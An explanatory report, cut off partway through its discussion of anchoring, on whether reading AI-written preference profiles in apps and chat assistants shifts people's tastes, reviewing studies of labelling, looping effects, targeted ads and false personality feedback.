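# How showing people an AI-written description of their preferences may change those preferences

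## What an AI-written preference profile is and how it could change its reader

A preference profile is an AI-written description of what a person likes, wants or values, based on their past behaviour or words. Recommender systems, the programs that decide which videos or songs an app offers next, have always used some record of their users' tastes, but the record was mostly numbers and users seldom saw it. In 2025 and 2026, several large companies began to write these records in ordinary language and show them to users. A visible profile is a preference profile that its subject can read, whether or not they can edit it. Reading one may simply inform people, or it may also change the tastes it describes. For example, someone who reads that they love horror films may then watch more of them, or fewer.

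Instagram's "Your Algorithm" is a simple example. It launched on 10 December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos, and expanded to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, users tap an icon to see an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations. They can type in topics they want more or less of and post the list to their Story, where friends can see it. Search Engine Land reported sample topics including horror movies, chess, thrifting and college football. Posts in the feed that come from a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running", so even people who never open the list see parts of the description.

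Spotify has something similar for music, called Taste Profile. It lets listeners see how the service interprets their taste and steer what appears on the homepage, according to Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization*. The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026) reported in March that the company would offer it first to paying listeners in New Zealand.

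The chat assistants write longer and more personal profiles. ChatGPT began in 2024 with a list of saved facts, many of which users had asked it to keep. It now runs a background process that draws on many conversations at once, and since June 2026 a summary page has shown the highlights. The worked example in OpenAI's *Dreaming* is a traveller who enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and likes a quiet dinner better than a crowded bar. Users can correct the summary by typing in a text field or highlighting a passage, and they can select "Don't mention this again", which leaves the original chat in place. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details that still shape the answers. (One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Allow Users to Edit Chat Memory Summaries*, that typing in the field changed nothing in the summary, though the same user was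 unsure what the field was for.)

Google followed in November 2026 with a "Memory summary" for its assistant Gemini, which sorts what Gemini has stored into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users can edit the entries directly and check a history of changes. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes deleting the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats she had, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats.

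Anthropic's assistant Claude keeps short files sorted by topic, and users can read, edit or delete each one. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says Claude does not store health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns that on. A default Claude profile will therefore contain a good deal about how someone likes their reports written and little about what they believe. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that deleting a chat does not remove the memory entries made from it, so a description can remain after the chat it was based on is gone.

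### The cycle from behaviour to description and back

An Axios reporter once asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has had it on record ever since that the reporter doesn't care for them (Axios, *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, 2025). The request and the resulting record are the first steps of a cycle that all of these products run.

A profile starts with a trace of behaviour, here a single request. Traces can also come from other services. Google lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Maps, Shopping and YouTube history among the sources that Gemini can use if the user connects them. The system then draws an inference from the trace. The reporter might have disliked lentils, run out of them, or been cooking for a guest who couldn't eat them, and the system chose the first explanation. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues,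 2026) distinguishes a memory, which is a fact extracted from what the user typed, from an inference, which is a conclusion the user never stated. Someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave has stated that they want sick leave. Anything the system concludes about their job, their health or how they get on with their manager is an inference.

The third step, writing the preference down, loses information. A recommender can store a weak preference as a small number, but a sentence such as "doesn't like lentils" has no obvious place for "probably" or "judging by one request last spring", so the reader sees an unqualified statement about themselves.

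The system then shows the sentence to the reader, who may correct it. A correction is much more informative than the lack of one, because people leave a line alone when they agree with it, when they never opened the page, and when it is slightly wrong but not worth the trouble of fixing. Either way, the profile then shapes what the person gets. The reporter receives recipes without lentils and cooks some of them. When the system next updates its description, it finds months of lentil-free cooking, which looks like strong support for the original guess, although the system's own suggestions produced much of it. Psychologists and sociologists call a description that helps make itself true a self-fulfilling prophecy.

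### Reading and exposure

In the lentil story, the suggestions alone could have caused the change, even if the reporter never read the profile. Change takes the exposure route when it comes from what a system shows or recommends on the basis of a profile, and this works just as well when the profile stays hidden. Recommendations plainly have some influence on behaviour. *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Meta, Instagram's owner, says its systems have become better at predicting what users will watch next and that people spend more time in the app as a result. Time spent is a poor measure of what people prefer, but the finding shows that their behaviour can change without their reading a description of themselves.

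Reading the profile can also change preferences directly. A person who has been told that they like quiet films might pick one at a cinema, where no recommender is involved, solely because of that description. This report is about that effect, which is hard to isolate in existing products because a user who edits their profile also changes their feed. When a reporter for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* added "snowboarding" to the list of interests, the first clip on returning to Reels was tagged as snowboarding, though it showed freestyle skiing. If the reporter had become keener on winter sports by March, the list, the clips or both could have been the cause.

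Chat assistants mix recommendation and description even more closely. In OpenAI's demonstration, a traveller asks for help with a trip to Singapore. The assistant steers them towards restaurants that take reservations because "you dislike cramped solo seating", and adds that their need for air conditioning is "unusually strict". Each remark combines a recommendation with a description of the traveller, and the second also compares them with other people. Someone who never visits the settings page can learn a fair amount about their own profile this way.

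To separate the routes, a researcher would have to keep the recommendations the same for everybody and vary only who sees the description.

### What might change, and in which direction

A film service might tell a user called Marta, "You prefer quiet, serious films." At least four things could then change, and researchers often measure only one of them.

- Her preference is her tendency to favour one kind of film over another when both are on offer.
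- Her report is what she says when someone asks, for instance a rating out of ten.
- Her self-description is the sort of viewer she takes herself to be.
- Her choice is what she actually puts on, which also depends on the catalogue, how tired she is and who else is on the sofa.

How people describe their tastes, what they choose, how they rate it and what they want often differ. Marta may call herself a lover of serious cinema and watch sitcoms every weeknight. She may give a bleak three-hour drama nine out of ten and never want to see another. So if an experiment finds that people become more willing to describe themselves in a profile's terms after reading it, it has shown a change in self-description. Further evidence is needed to show that they want or watch anything different. The profile itself has a similar weakness, because the AI infers preferences from choices or passing remarks,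 which may not match what the person wants.

Saying that the profile changes Marta's preferences assumes that she had definite ones before the service described them. For some things she surely did, such as whether she can stand horror. But many preferences are constructed, meaning that people form them when they are asked or have to choose, from whatever comes to mind at the time, rather than recalling a stable preference they already had. If Marta has never considered whether she likes quiet films, she has no existing preference for the profile to distort, and its description becomes one of the things she uses to make up her mind. The sensible comparison is then between the preference she forms after reading the profile and the one she would have formed without it, but nobody can observe both in the same person.

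Suppose that without the profile, Marta would have rated quiet dramas 7 out of 10 on average and loud comedies 6. After reading it, she might rate them 8 and 5. This is uptake, a movement of later preferences towards what the profile says, whatever the cause. If she rated them differently because she came to see herself as a serious-film person, it is identity uptake. If the profile's description pulled her ratings towards it without changing her self-image, it is anchoring. She might also have given the ratings she thought the service expected.

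She might also go the other way and end at 6 and 7. Perhaps the sentence made her feel restricted, and she watched a car-chase film to prove it wrong. Psychologists would call this reactance, which means resisting something that feels like a threat to one's freedom.

Her ratings may instead stay at 7 and 6, but she now has words for a taste she could not name before. She searches for slow dramas, finds some good ones and wastes fewer evenings. The profile has helped her express a preference without changing it. Finally, she may read the line and forget it.

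Marta's viewing history could look the same under uptake and under clearer expression, because in both cases she watches more quiet dramas. Someone worried about manipulation and someone selling the feature could therefore cite the same log. Averages can also mislead. If one reader moves a point towards the profile and another moves a point away, the mean change is zero even though both readers changed.

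### How people react to what a model infers about them

In a study published in May 2026, Monteiro and colleagues came closer than most to the real situation by having participants read conclusions that a language model had drawn from their own conversations. The eighteen participants were regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, and fifteen used such systems daily. Each gave an exported chat history to a tool called the Reflective Layer, which extracted facts from the messages and then generated inferences in six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Participants could trace every inference back to the messages behind it.

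After browsing for about fifteen minutes, each person chose one inference per category that stood out to them. The tool then added the remaining inference in each category that it had scored as most sensitive. Each person had twelve inferences, except one who had eleven, for a total of 215. Participants rated each inference on five-point scales, including accuracy, usefulness, comfort and surprise, and then gave interviews.

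Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate (4 or 5) and another 7% as neutral. Comfort averaged 3.97 out of 5. When asked how the whole set made them feel, they scored "interested" at 4.33 and "upset" at 1.67. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 4.82 for the 82 that scored lowest on both. Participants found 22 inferences, about a tenth of the total, both uncomfortable and wrong. One participant objected that a single request had been treated as a standing habit, the same problem as in the lentil example.

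Participants were more comfortable with the platform using inferences about their interests (4.17) than about their relationships (3.11), so readers may show fairly little resistance to descriptions of taste, the main content of Instagram's and Spotify's profiles. Some participants also felt they were learning something. One compared the tool to "a lens or a prism back into my own life" and said it showed patterns they might never have noticed in the logs. Someone who reads a profile this way is open to learning from it, and presumably also to being persuaded by it.

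The study doesn't show which of those happened. Participants judged accuracy after reading the inference, so a rating of 5 might mean "yes, I knew that about myself" or "yes, now that you mention it". Monteiro and colleagues were studying privacy, so they didn't measure anyone's preferences before and after or include a group who read no inferences. The 77% is also not an accuracy rate for profiles in general, since half the inferences were selected because they had caught the participant's attention and the other half because they were sensitive. The researchers also used their own tool, and ChatGPT's memory may produce different inferences from the same chats.

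### Why much of the evidence comes from elsewhere

There is little direct evidence on whether reading an AI-written profile changes people's preferences, although a profile trial on the film-rating site MovieLens addresses part of the question. A direct test would show a random half of a service's users their real profiles, leave everyone's recommendations alone, and compare the two groups' preferences some weeks later. Companies are well placed to run this test because they control who sees the profiles and already have the viewing logs.

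The effects of accurate profiles are also hard to study. If the service is right that Marta likes quiet films, her later behaviour will match the description whether or not she reads it. Psychologists get round this by giving people descriptions that have nothing to do with them. These have included labels, made-up personality results, scores supposedly from an algorithm, and even choices the person never made. If people who receive a random description move towards it, and a comparison group does not, accuracy cannot explain the change.

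Experiments that use false feedback differ from real use of a profile. A participant usually receives a label once, from a stranger, and the experiment ends within the hour. A real profile is mostly accurate, appears in an app that its reader opens every day, and is updated as the reader changes. Its accuracy might make it more persuasive than an experimental label, or it might leave less for the profile to change in the reader's preferences. But real profiles also contain some invented claims, so false feedback is closer to practice than it sounds.

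## The view that people grow into the descriptions given of them

Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that people change to fit the way others describe them. If they are right, a visible profile could cause identity uptake, where Marta comes to see herself as a serious-film person because her profile describes her as one. This would be a visible profile's most far-reaching effect, because Marta would keep that self-image in places where the film service has no influence, such as a bookshop or a friend's house.

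### Hacking's looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking developed the best-known version of the idea, beginning with a 1983 talk published in 1986. Hacking studied what happens when people learn how scientists have classified them, as with a psychiatric diagnosis. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, quotes Hacking's 1995 summary, in which classified people "tend to conform to or grow into" the descriptions that others give of them. People changed by a classification also develop in other directions and no longer quite fit it, so experts have to keep revising it. Hacking called this two-way process the looping effect.

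In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) discusses the example of multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared of people who seemed to have more than one personality. Doctors had discussed the condition a century earlier and largely forgotten it. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people developed the symptoms. The first patients had the symptoms that psychiatrists expected, with two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was seventeen. The higher number became part of the standard picture, and therapists began to coax more personalities out of their patients. Psychiatrists also settled on a cause, sexual abuse in early childhood that the patient had repressed, and patients who knew the theory retrieved such memories. Talk shows spread the theory to the public. In 1983 Hacking had said confidently that there could never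 be "split bars", where people with multiple personalities would socialize as gay people did in gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have a set of distinct personalities, and patients stopped showing them.

A history like this has no comparison group, so it can't prove that the diagnosis caused the symptoms. Believers in the diagnosis say that such patients always existed but nobody had recognised them, while sceptics say that there were never any. Hacking avoids the dispute by making a more modest claim that he thinks both sides could accept, which is that in 1955 being a multiple was not a way to be a person. Nobody then understood themselves, or dealt with their family and employers, as a multiple, but by 1985 some people did.

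The modest claim also covers conditions that existed before they had a name. Hacking's 2006 essay for the London Review of Books, *Making Up People*, applies it to high-functioning autism. Hacking thinks it absolutely false that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950, but he also thinks they did not yet understand themselves that way or live among others who saw them that way. Similarly, Marta may have enjoyed quiet films for years before any service told her so, and her profile may still give her a new way to think about herself and explain herself to friends.

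### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, introduced a simpler idea to sociology, in which a false belief about a situation leads people to act in a new way that makes the belief true. In Merton's imaginary example, a sound bank fails because a rumour that it is failing leads all the depositors to ask for their money at once. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. For example, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, and some of the excluded workers, with few other jobs open to them, then took work during strikes.

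In both examples, other people acted on a description and left its subjects with little choice. The subjects did not need to believe it, since a bank has no self-image and the excluded workers did not have to agree with the unions. Psychologists have produced the same effect in the laboratory. Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, recount a 1977 experiment by Mark Snyder and colleagues in which people talked by telephone to a partner after seeing a photograph of an attractive or unattractive person, which they wrongly believed showed the partner. The callers' expectations affected how they talked, and their partners came to behave as the stereotype predicted, though nobody had told the partners anything about themselves.

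For a preference profile, this corresponds to the exposure route, which works even if Marta reads nothing about herself. The long record of research on self-fulfilling prophecies therefore supports identity uptake less strongly than it first appears to.

A self-fulfilling prophecy also differs from a loop. Tsou mainly objects that Hacking treats any reaction to a classification as a looping effect. People often change when they learn how others classify them, which Tsou calls classificatory feedback. For a looping effect, a significant number of the people in the class must change in the same way, and by enough that experts have to revise the classification. A diagnosis of depression will change how a patient feels and behaves, but it doesn't necessarily force psychiatrists to redefine depression.

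If Marta only becomes keener on quiet films, her profile can stay as it is, because it now fits her better. A loop would begin if she went beyond the profile, as the patients went beyond their diagnosis when the number of their personalities rose from three to seventeen. She might move on from quiet dramas to silent films. The service would then add silent films to her profile, and she would read the new version and perhaps go further still. This could happen much faster than with a diagnosis, since software updates the profile automatically and only one person's behaviour has to change. Such a loop is a conjecture, and there seem to be no documented cases.

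### Inferring one's own tastes from one's behaviour

Hacking and Merton leave open how a description gets into someone's self-image. The social psychologist Daryl Bem offered a mechanism in his self-perception theory of the late 1960s and early 1970s. He proposed that people partly learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they have done and the circumstances in which they did it. A man who wonders whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he always eats it. Bem limited this claim to cases where the inner evidence is weak or ambiguous.

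An AI-written profile draws conclusions about its reader from past behavior, as an outsider would. The system's record of what Marta watched is longer and more exact than her memory, and she might have reached the same conclusion if she had gone through the record herself. If she has no settled view about quiet films, she has good reason to take the profile's conclusion seriously.

But Bem's observer also considers the circumstances. Someone who ate brown bread because the shop had run out of white has learned nothing about their tastes. Profiles often omit the circumstances, as ChatGPT's did when it turned one request for a meal plan into a standing dislike of lentils. A reader who remembers the circumstances can reject the inference, but one who has forgotten them may adopt a dislike that their behaviour never supported.

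If the theory is right, descriptions should have the most effect where people are unsure of themselves, and little where they can't connect the description to anything they have done.

### From diagnoses to profiles

Hacking wrote about public categories supported by institutions and experts, whereas a profile describes one person. He listed five elements that interact when a classification changes people, and one can look for each of them in a profile.

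| Element | Multiple personality | A visible profile |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A diagnosis with standard symptoms | A line such as "You prefer quiet, serious films" |
| People | Unhappy people who were struggling to cope | One user |
| Institutions | Clinics, a professional society, training weekends, talk shows | The company that runs the service |
| Knowledge | Accepted claims, such as early abuse as the cause | The user's data, and common beliefs about how well apps know people |
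| Experts | Psychiatrists and therapists | The AI system, if the reader regards it as one |

Much less reinforces an AI-written profile than reinforced a diagnosis of multiple personality. A patient with that diagnosis had a therapist who asked to meet the other personalities, fellow patients who had them too, and eventually a bar to go to, while Marta has only a sentence on a settings page. Hacking warns philosophers, himself included, against writing as if names alone could change people. He insists that names and people interact through institutions, experts and what passes for knowledge. His account therefore implies that a description nobody else reads or acts on should have little effect.

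Some of the missing elements can come from outside the profile, though. Many of the interests on Instagram's lists, such as chess and thrifting, are already public categories with clubs, forums and well-known enthusiasts. A user who sees "thrifting" on the list and decides that this is who they are can find a community within minutes, and the community may change them more than the list did. If users post the list to their Story, the people who see it may also expect them to live up to it. Someone told privately that they like strong air conditioning has no such community to join.

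*The looping effects of psychological theories* (2025) extends Hacking's idea of looping from classifications, such as diagnoses, to theories in psychology. A profile that lists and explains a person's habits resembles a small theory of that person, so looping may apply to it too.

Hacking acknowledges a rival view that treatments, whether drugs or behavioural therapy, change people and ideas do not. Applied to profiles, this view implies that nearly all the change comes from exposure to recommendations and almost none from the description. Historical cases can't settle the question, because patients who received a diagnosis nearly always received treatment as well. Experiments can separate the two effects by giving people the description alone.

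### Donors, schoolchildren and voters

Psychologists began to run such experiments in the 1970s. In 1973 Robert Kraut published a door-to-door study of giving. A canvasser asked householders for a donation, told some of those who gave that they were charitable, told some of those who refused that they were uncharitable, and gave the rest no label. Later, a collector for a different charity called. Donors labeled "charitable" gave more than other donors, and refusers labeled "uncharitable" gave less than other refusers. The study compared people within each group because those who give once are likely to give again whatever anyone calls them. It also measured actual money given, so its results don't rely on people's own reports of change. However, it doesn't fully isolate the effect of self-image, because donors might have learned that giving earns a compliment and given again without thinking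 any differently about themselves.

Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen compared labelling with persuasion in 1975. For several days, adults at a Chicago school told one class of fifth-graders that they were neat and tidy and told a second class that they ought to be tidy. A third class heard neither message. The class labelled tidy littered least, and it still littered less than the persuaded class at a later check. In a second experiment, on arithmetic, telling children that they were good at it or worked hard at it was also more effective than telling them that they should. The study supports the view that descriptions can achieve more than instructions. But the tidiness experiment had only one class per message, so differences between the teachers or classes could have produced some of the gap. Pupils who hear daily that they are tidy may also realise that adults are watching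 for litter.

The largest dispute over this kind of wording concerns voting. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that surveys asking people about being "a voter" in an upcoming election raised turnout by more than ten percentage points compared with surveys asking about "voting". They checked turnout against official records, but the two turnout experiments had only 133 and 214 participants. Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the test by telephone with more than four thousand people in the 2014 primaries in three states, and in 2016 reported no effect. Bryan and colleagues replied that those primaries were too dull for an appeal to identity to work, and in 2019 Bryan and two co-authors argued that a different analysis of Gerber's data showed an effect.

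A ten-point effect from a single noun was surprising, and the larger experiment is the better guide to what a company or campaign should expect. The dispute bears only indirectly on profiles, because "Be a voter" offers people an identity they could earn by voting, whereas readers of a profile are told they have already earned one. Still, the larger experiment should discourage anyone who expects a few words about identity to have large effects on behaviour.

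### Targeted ads as labels

Online advertising is a closer comparison, because the label comes from a machine that has recorded what the person did. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, report four studies of ads that companies choose based on someone's browsing, and argue that such an ad works as an implied label. The ad may not describe the viewer, but a viewer who knows why it appeared can infer what the advertiser thinks of them.

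Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the studies. In it, 188 students spent ten minutes on the internet, much of it on sites they chose. The researchers then showed them all the same ad for an invented restaurant called Eatery 21, with the slogan "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". They told some students that the ad was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on their age, gender and similar facts, and gave a third group no explanation. All the students then saw a discount coupon for the restaurant and said how likely they were to buy it.

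Students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say the ad implied they had sophisticated food preferences, and to say they would buy the coupon. Students who thought the advertiser had picked them by age and gender were no keener on the coupon than students who heard no explanation. This fits Bem's theory well, because browsing is something a person does, so a conclusion drawn from it could reveal their tastes in a way that an ad sent to every nineteen-year-old woman does not.

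The design comes close to what a test of visible profiles needs, since everyone received the same recommendation and only its apparent basis varied. But students may have found the coupon more attractive because they reasoned that an ad based on their browsing was more likely to suit them, rather than because they saw themselves differently.

A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Participants who saw an ad for an environmentally friendly product, and believed that it reflected their behaviour, were more likely than others to donate to an environmental cause afterwards. Believing that they were greener than they had thought would give them a reason to donate, but believing that the product would suit them would not. Summers and colleagues also found that participants' self-perceptions moved towards the implied label and that these self-perceptions then affected behaviour.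 The result is still modest, because participants donated shortly after a reminder of the environment and may not have been any greener a month later.

The label also had to be plausible. Ads for outdoor products did not change the self-perceptions or behaviour of people with no interest in the outdoors, and Summers and colleagues conclude that the targeting must be at least moderately accurate. Reczek's example of a suitable target is someone who hikes occasionally. Such a person has some behaviour for the label to build on but does not yet consider themselves a hiker.

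This suggests that wildly mistaken profiles are less of a concern than those closer to the truth. A service that tells a lifelong indoor person that they love camping will probably just look foolish. But someone who watched three hiking videos might accept the exaggeration "You love the outdoors." In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants rated about three quarters of the inferences from their own chats as accurate, so most lines of a real profile may well seem plausible to the person described.

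People can also make a description plausible for themselves. Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, reviews two interview-based studies in which people looked at the interests that advertising systems had assigned to them. When they found an odd one, many assumed that it must reflect something they had done online, even if they couldn't remember what, and some looked for reasons that would justify a mistaken entry. Bem described people who reason from behaviour to attitude. These people started with the attitude and went looking for the behaviour. (Whether people notice a false description at all is a separate matter with its own experiments, including those on how readily people accept vague ones.)

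Ads for restaurants and green products imply flattering things, and people might accept a compliment from almost anyone. Petro also tested unflattering ads. The 120 participants were split into five groups, four of which saw ads that were either personalised or ordinary and either favourable or unfavourable, while the fifth saw no ads. The results gave some support to the idea that unfavourable personalised ads can temporarily shift how people see themselves. The data did not support Petro's hypothesis that this happens because such ads make people feel observed, and self-esteem made no detectable difference to the effect. However, each group had only about 24 people, so the study could have missed real effects. Petro also describes a 2018 experiment by Megan French in which women received a career recommendation supposedly based on their entire Facebook history, and this too influenced how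 they saw themselves. A profile that summarises years of someone's behaviour is more like French's recommendation than like an ad based on ten minutes of browsing.

### False personality results

In the ad studies, people had to infer the label. Personality tests give it to them directly, and researchers can assign the results at random.

In *A self-fulfillment phenomenon due to outcome feedback of pop psychological tests* (Sakamoto, Miura and colleagues, 1995), 64 women students in Japan took either a popular test, of the kind found in magazines, or an academic one. The researchers then told each student that she was extroverted or introverted, regardless of her answers, and had her talk with a stranger. Students told they were extroverted were more active in the conversation than those told they were introverted. An English-language report, *Popular psychological tests and self-fulfilling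 prophecy* (Sakamoto, Miura and colleagues, 2000), appears to describe the same experiment, so it is probably not separate evidence.

This is one of the few studies to measure what people did after reading a false description of themselves. It also bears on Hacking's list, because the effect appeared whether the result came from a popular or an academic test. If that is right, a description can influence people without much scientific authority, and an app's profile may not need any. But with only 64 people in four conditions, or about 16 in each, the study could easily have missed a difference between the two kinds of test. Comparing extroverts with introverts also leaves it unclear whether one group became livelier, the other became shyer, or both. And students who had just read a test result in a laboratory may have behaved as they thought the experimenter expected, which psychologists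 call a demand effect. Most of the research on labels has this problem.

Walther and colleagues tested something closer to AI-written feedback. They asked 212 students at an American university to answer four questions about their lives, such as what they did for fun with friends. Half were told to present themselves as extraverts and half as introverts, using true examples. Half posted their answers on a public blog, and the other half submitted them privately to a program that supposedly analysed personality from writing. Half of each group then received a short description of their personality, either from a supposed graduate student on the blog or from the program. The descriptions involved no real analysis and always matched the part the student had played. All the students then rated their own personality on ten 11-point scales, where higher scores meant more extraversion. The average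 ratings were as follows.

| Part played | Blog, no feedback | Blog, feedback | Program, no feedback | Program, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert | 8.50 | 7.88 | 7.94 | 7.49 |
| Extravert | 8.62 | 8.83 | 8.58 | 8.69 |

In all four comparisons, students who received feedback were closer to the part they had played than those who did not. Walther and colleagues tested the whole pattern at once and found support for it (correlation of 0.21, one-tailed p = 0.001). They conclude that feedback magnifies the change that comes from presenting oneself in a certain way.

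The evidence that feedback itself had an effect is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the test also counted the general difference between students who had played extraverts and those who had played introverts. That difference could exist without any feedback. A separate calculation from the published averages, spreads and group sizes shows that feedback moved ratings by an average of 0.35 points towards the part played across the four comparisons. The standard error was about 0.23, so the shift could plausibly be due to chance. By contrast, the parts that students played made a difference of 0.73 points, about three times its standard error. What the students had just written about themselves therefore seems to have affected their ratings more than the feedback from someone else.

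The results also fit poorly with the earlier study that Walther and colleagues set out to extend. In 2008, Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock found that playing a part on a public blog changed people's self-descriptions, even without feedback, while doing so in a private document did not. In the 2011 data, the students who received no feedback showed almost no difference on the blog (8.62 against 8.50) and a larger one in private (8.58 against 7.94). With about 27 people in each group, neither difference is precise, but they don't suggest that an audience is necessary. If it isn't, a profile that only its subject reads could still affect that person.

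Neither study provides much evidence about which descriptions people accept. *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self-Concept* (García-Arch, Sabio-Albert and Fuentemilla, 2025) examined that question. Participants recorded themselves talking about their personality, believing that three other people would listen. The next day, they decided whether each of a series of adjectives described them, then rated how well it did from 1 to 8. After each rating, they saw a computer-generated score presented as the listeners' average rating of them. Then they rated themselves on every adjective again.

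Feedback could fit a person's existing view of themselves or conflict with it. If someone says they are sociable and rates themselves 6, a score of 7.5 from the listeners fits that view and is stronger, while a score of 3 conflicts with it. In the first experiment, with 33 students after exclusions, ratings moved an average of 0.62 points towards feedback that fitted and 0.46 points away from feedback that conflicted. These averages are adjusted for how far the feedback was from the original rating and how much room the scale left for change.

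Most participants thought well of themselves, so feedback that fitted their self-views was usually also flattering, and the first experiment could not separate the effects of fit and flattery. In the second experiment, García-Arch and colleagues gave participants an even mix of flattering and unflattering feedback that either fitted or conflicted with their self-views. Across the second and third experiments, fit strongly influenced how much people changed their self-ratings, and flattery had a moderate influence. The samples were small and consisted of students. Participants also rated themselves on the same adjectives before and after seeing someone else's score, so they may have adjusted their ratings without changing how they saw themselves.

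Even so, the result agrees with the finding about outdoor ads and refines it, because people accepted descriptions that exaggerated traits they already believed they had. If profiles work the same way, they would rarely give people tastes they didn't already think they had. Marta, who already thinks of herself as fairly serious, would become a little more so, while her sitcom-loving neighbour would ignore the same line or move the other way. Users' tastes could then slowly become more pronounced without any wrong entries in their profiles to reveal the change.

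The plausibility of a description may matter less for how it makes people feel than for how they see themselves. Walther and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people for how they played a game. Players who knew the praise was random still felt better, and rated their own performance more highly, than players who received only neutral prompts. The effect was as large as it was among players who believed the praise was sincere. A flattering profile might therefore please readers who don't believe it, and pleased readers may use the service more, even if their preferences stay the same.

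### From traits to tastes

Nearly all of this research concerns traits, such as being generous, tidy, environmentally conscious or extroverted. A preference profile mostly describes tastes, and there are reasons to expect tastes to respond differently to being described.

Traits are general, so a person who accepts one has many ways to act on it. Someone who comes to see themselves as green can donate, recycle and buy a different washing powder, while someone told that they like films with subtitles has far fewer options. Most of the traits in these studies are also ones people are glad to have, whereas few people would be proud to learn that they prefer window seats. Tastes that carry some prestige, such as serious cinema or sophisticated food, probably work more like traits, because accepting them also improves people's opinion of themselves.

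Bem's condition about weak inner evidence supports the same conclusion. Nobody has a direct sensation of being charitable, so other people's opinions are useful evidence. But people who eat lentils can tell fairly clearly whether they like them, and can check again at the next meal. Readers should therefore be hard to persuade about things they have tried many times, and easier to persuade about things they have hardly tried or general tendencies that no single experience can confirm, such as a liking for depth over entertainment.

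Tsou gives a further reason for doubt, arguing that some classifications pick out biological differences that stay the same however people react to the label. One example is introversion, the trait these experiments use most. Tsou cites evidence that introverts have a higher resting level of arousal in the brain and salivate more in response to a lemon drop. If Tsou is right, a false test result might make an introvert talk more to a stranger for a few minutes without changing the introversion itself. Some tastes may have a similar basis. A person who finds loud noises unpleasant could come to call themselves a fan of action films, and even watch several, without ever enjoying them.

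The line between traits and tastes is less clear in profiles written by chat assistants. Monteiro and colleagues' tool inferred identity and psychological traits, as well as interests, from ordinary ChatGPT histories. When OpenAI's demonstration assistant calls a traveller's need for air conditioning "unusually strict", it describes a preference as if it were a character trait. Such descriptions are closer to the labels in the experiments than a list of film genres is, and they are probably the ones people are most likely to adopt as part of their identity.

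The studies also differ in which part of a preference they measured. García-Arch and colleagues measured self-description, as did Walther and colleagues. Kraut measured behaviour, as did Sakamoto and colleagues. Summers and colleagues measured self-description, intentions and a donation. None of the studies measured enjoyment. The students who learned that they had sophisticated tastes said they were more likely to buy the coupon, but they could not try the food because Eatery 21 did not exist.

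## The view that a profile works as an anchor or an expectation

People can act on a description without believing that it fits them. Marta might rate a quiet drama 8 instead of 7 because the profile's line about quiet, serious films is fresh in her mind. Or she might pick the drama when watching with friends who have seen her profile, because they seem to expect it.

The main alternative to identity uptake is the view that most uptake happens because the profile works as an anchor or an expectation. This view assumes less, because a judgement or a single choice can shift within minutes, whereas a self-image presumably takes longer to change. It also predicts narrower effects. An anchor affects judgements that people make with it in mind, and an expectation matters where somebody might hold it, so neither should affect Marta's choices in a bookshop.

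The view can also explain some of the evidence for identity uptake, such as self-ratings moving towards fitting scores in the study by García-Arch and colleagues. But simple anchoring doesn't explain why conflicting scores pushed self-ratings away.

### How anchors work

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The number on the wheel affected the estimates, although everyone knew it was random. In 1997 Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler found an effect even with absurd anchors, using the years 1215 and 1992 for the date of Einstein's first visit to the United States.

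The older explanation, insufficient adjustment, is that people start at the anchor, move towards a more plausible answer, and stop too soon. Someone who starts at 1992 might work back through the decades and settle on the first year that seems possible, which will probably be later than the correct year.

According to Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, the predominant explanation is now selective recall. When people consider the anchor as a possible answer, they recall mostly evidence that fits it, and they base their judgment on that evidence. Some researchers combine the two explanations, and think that people adjust from the anchor when they give a question little thought and search their memories when they think harder.

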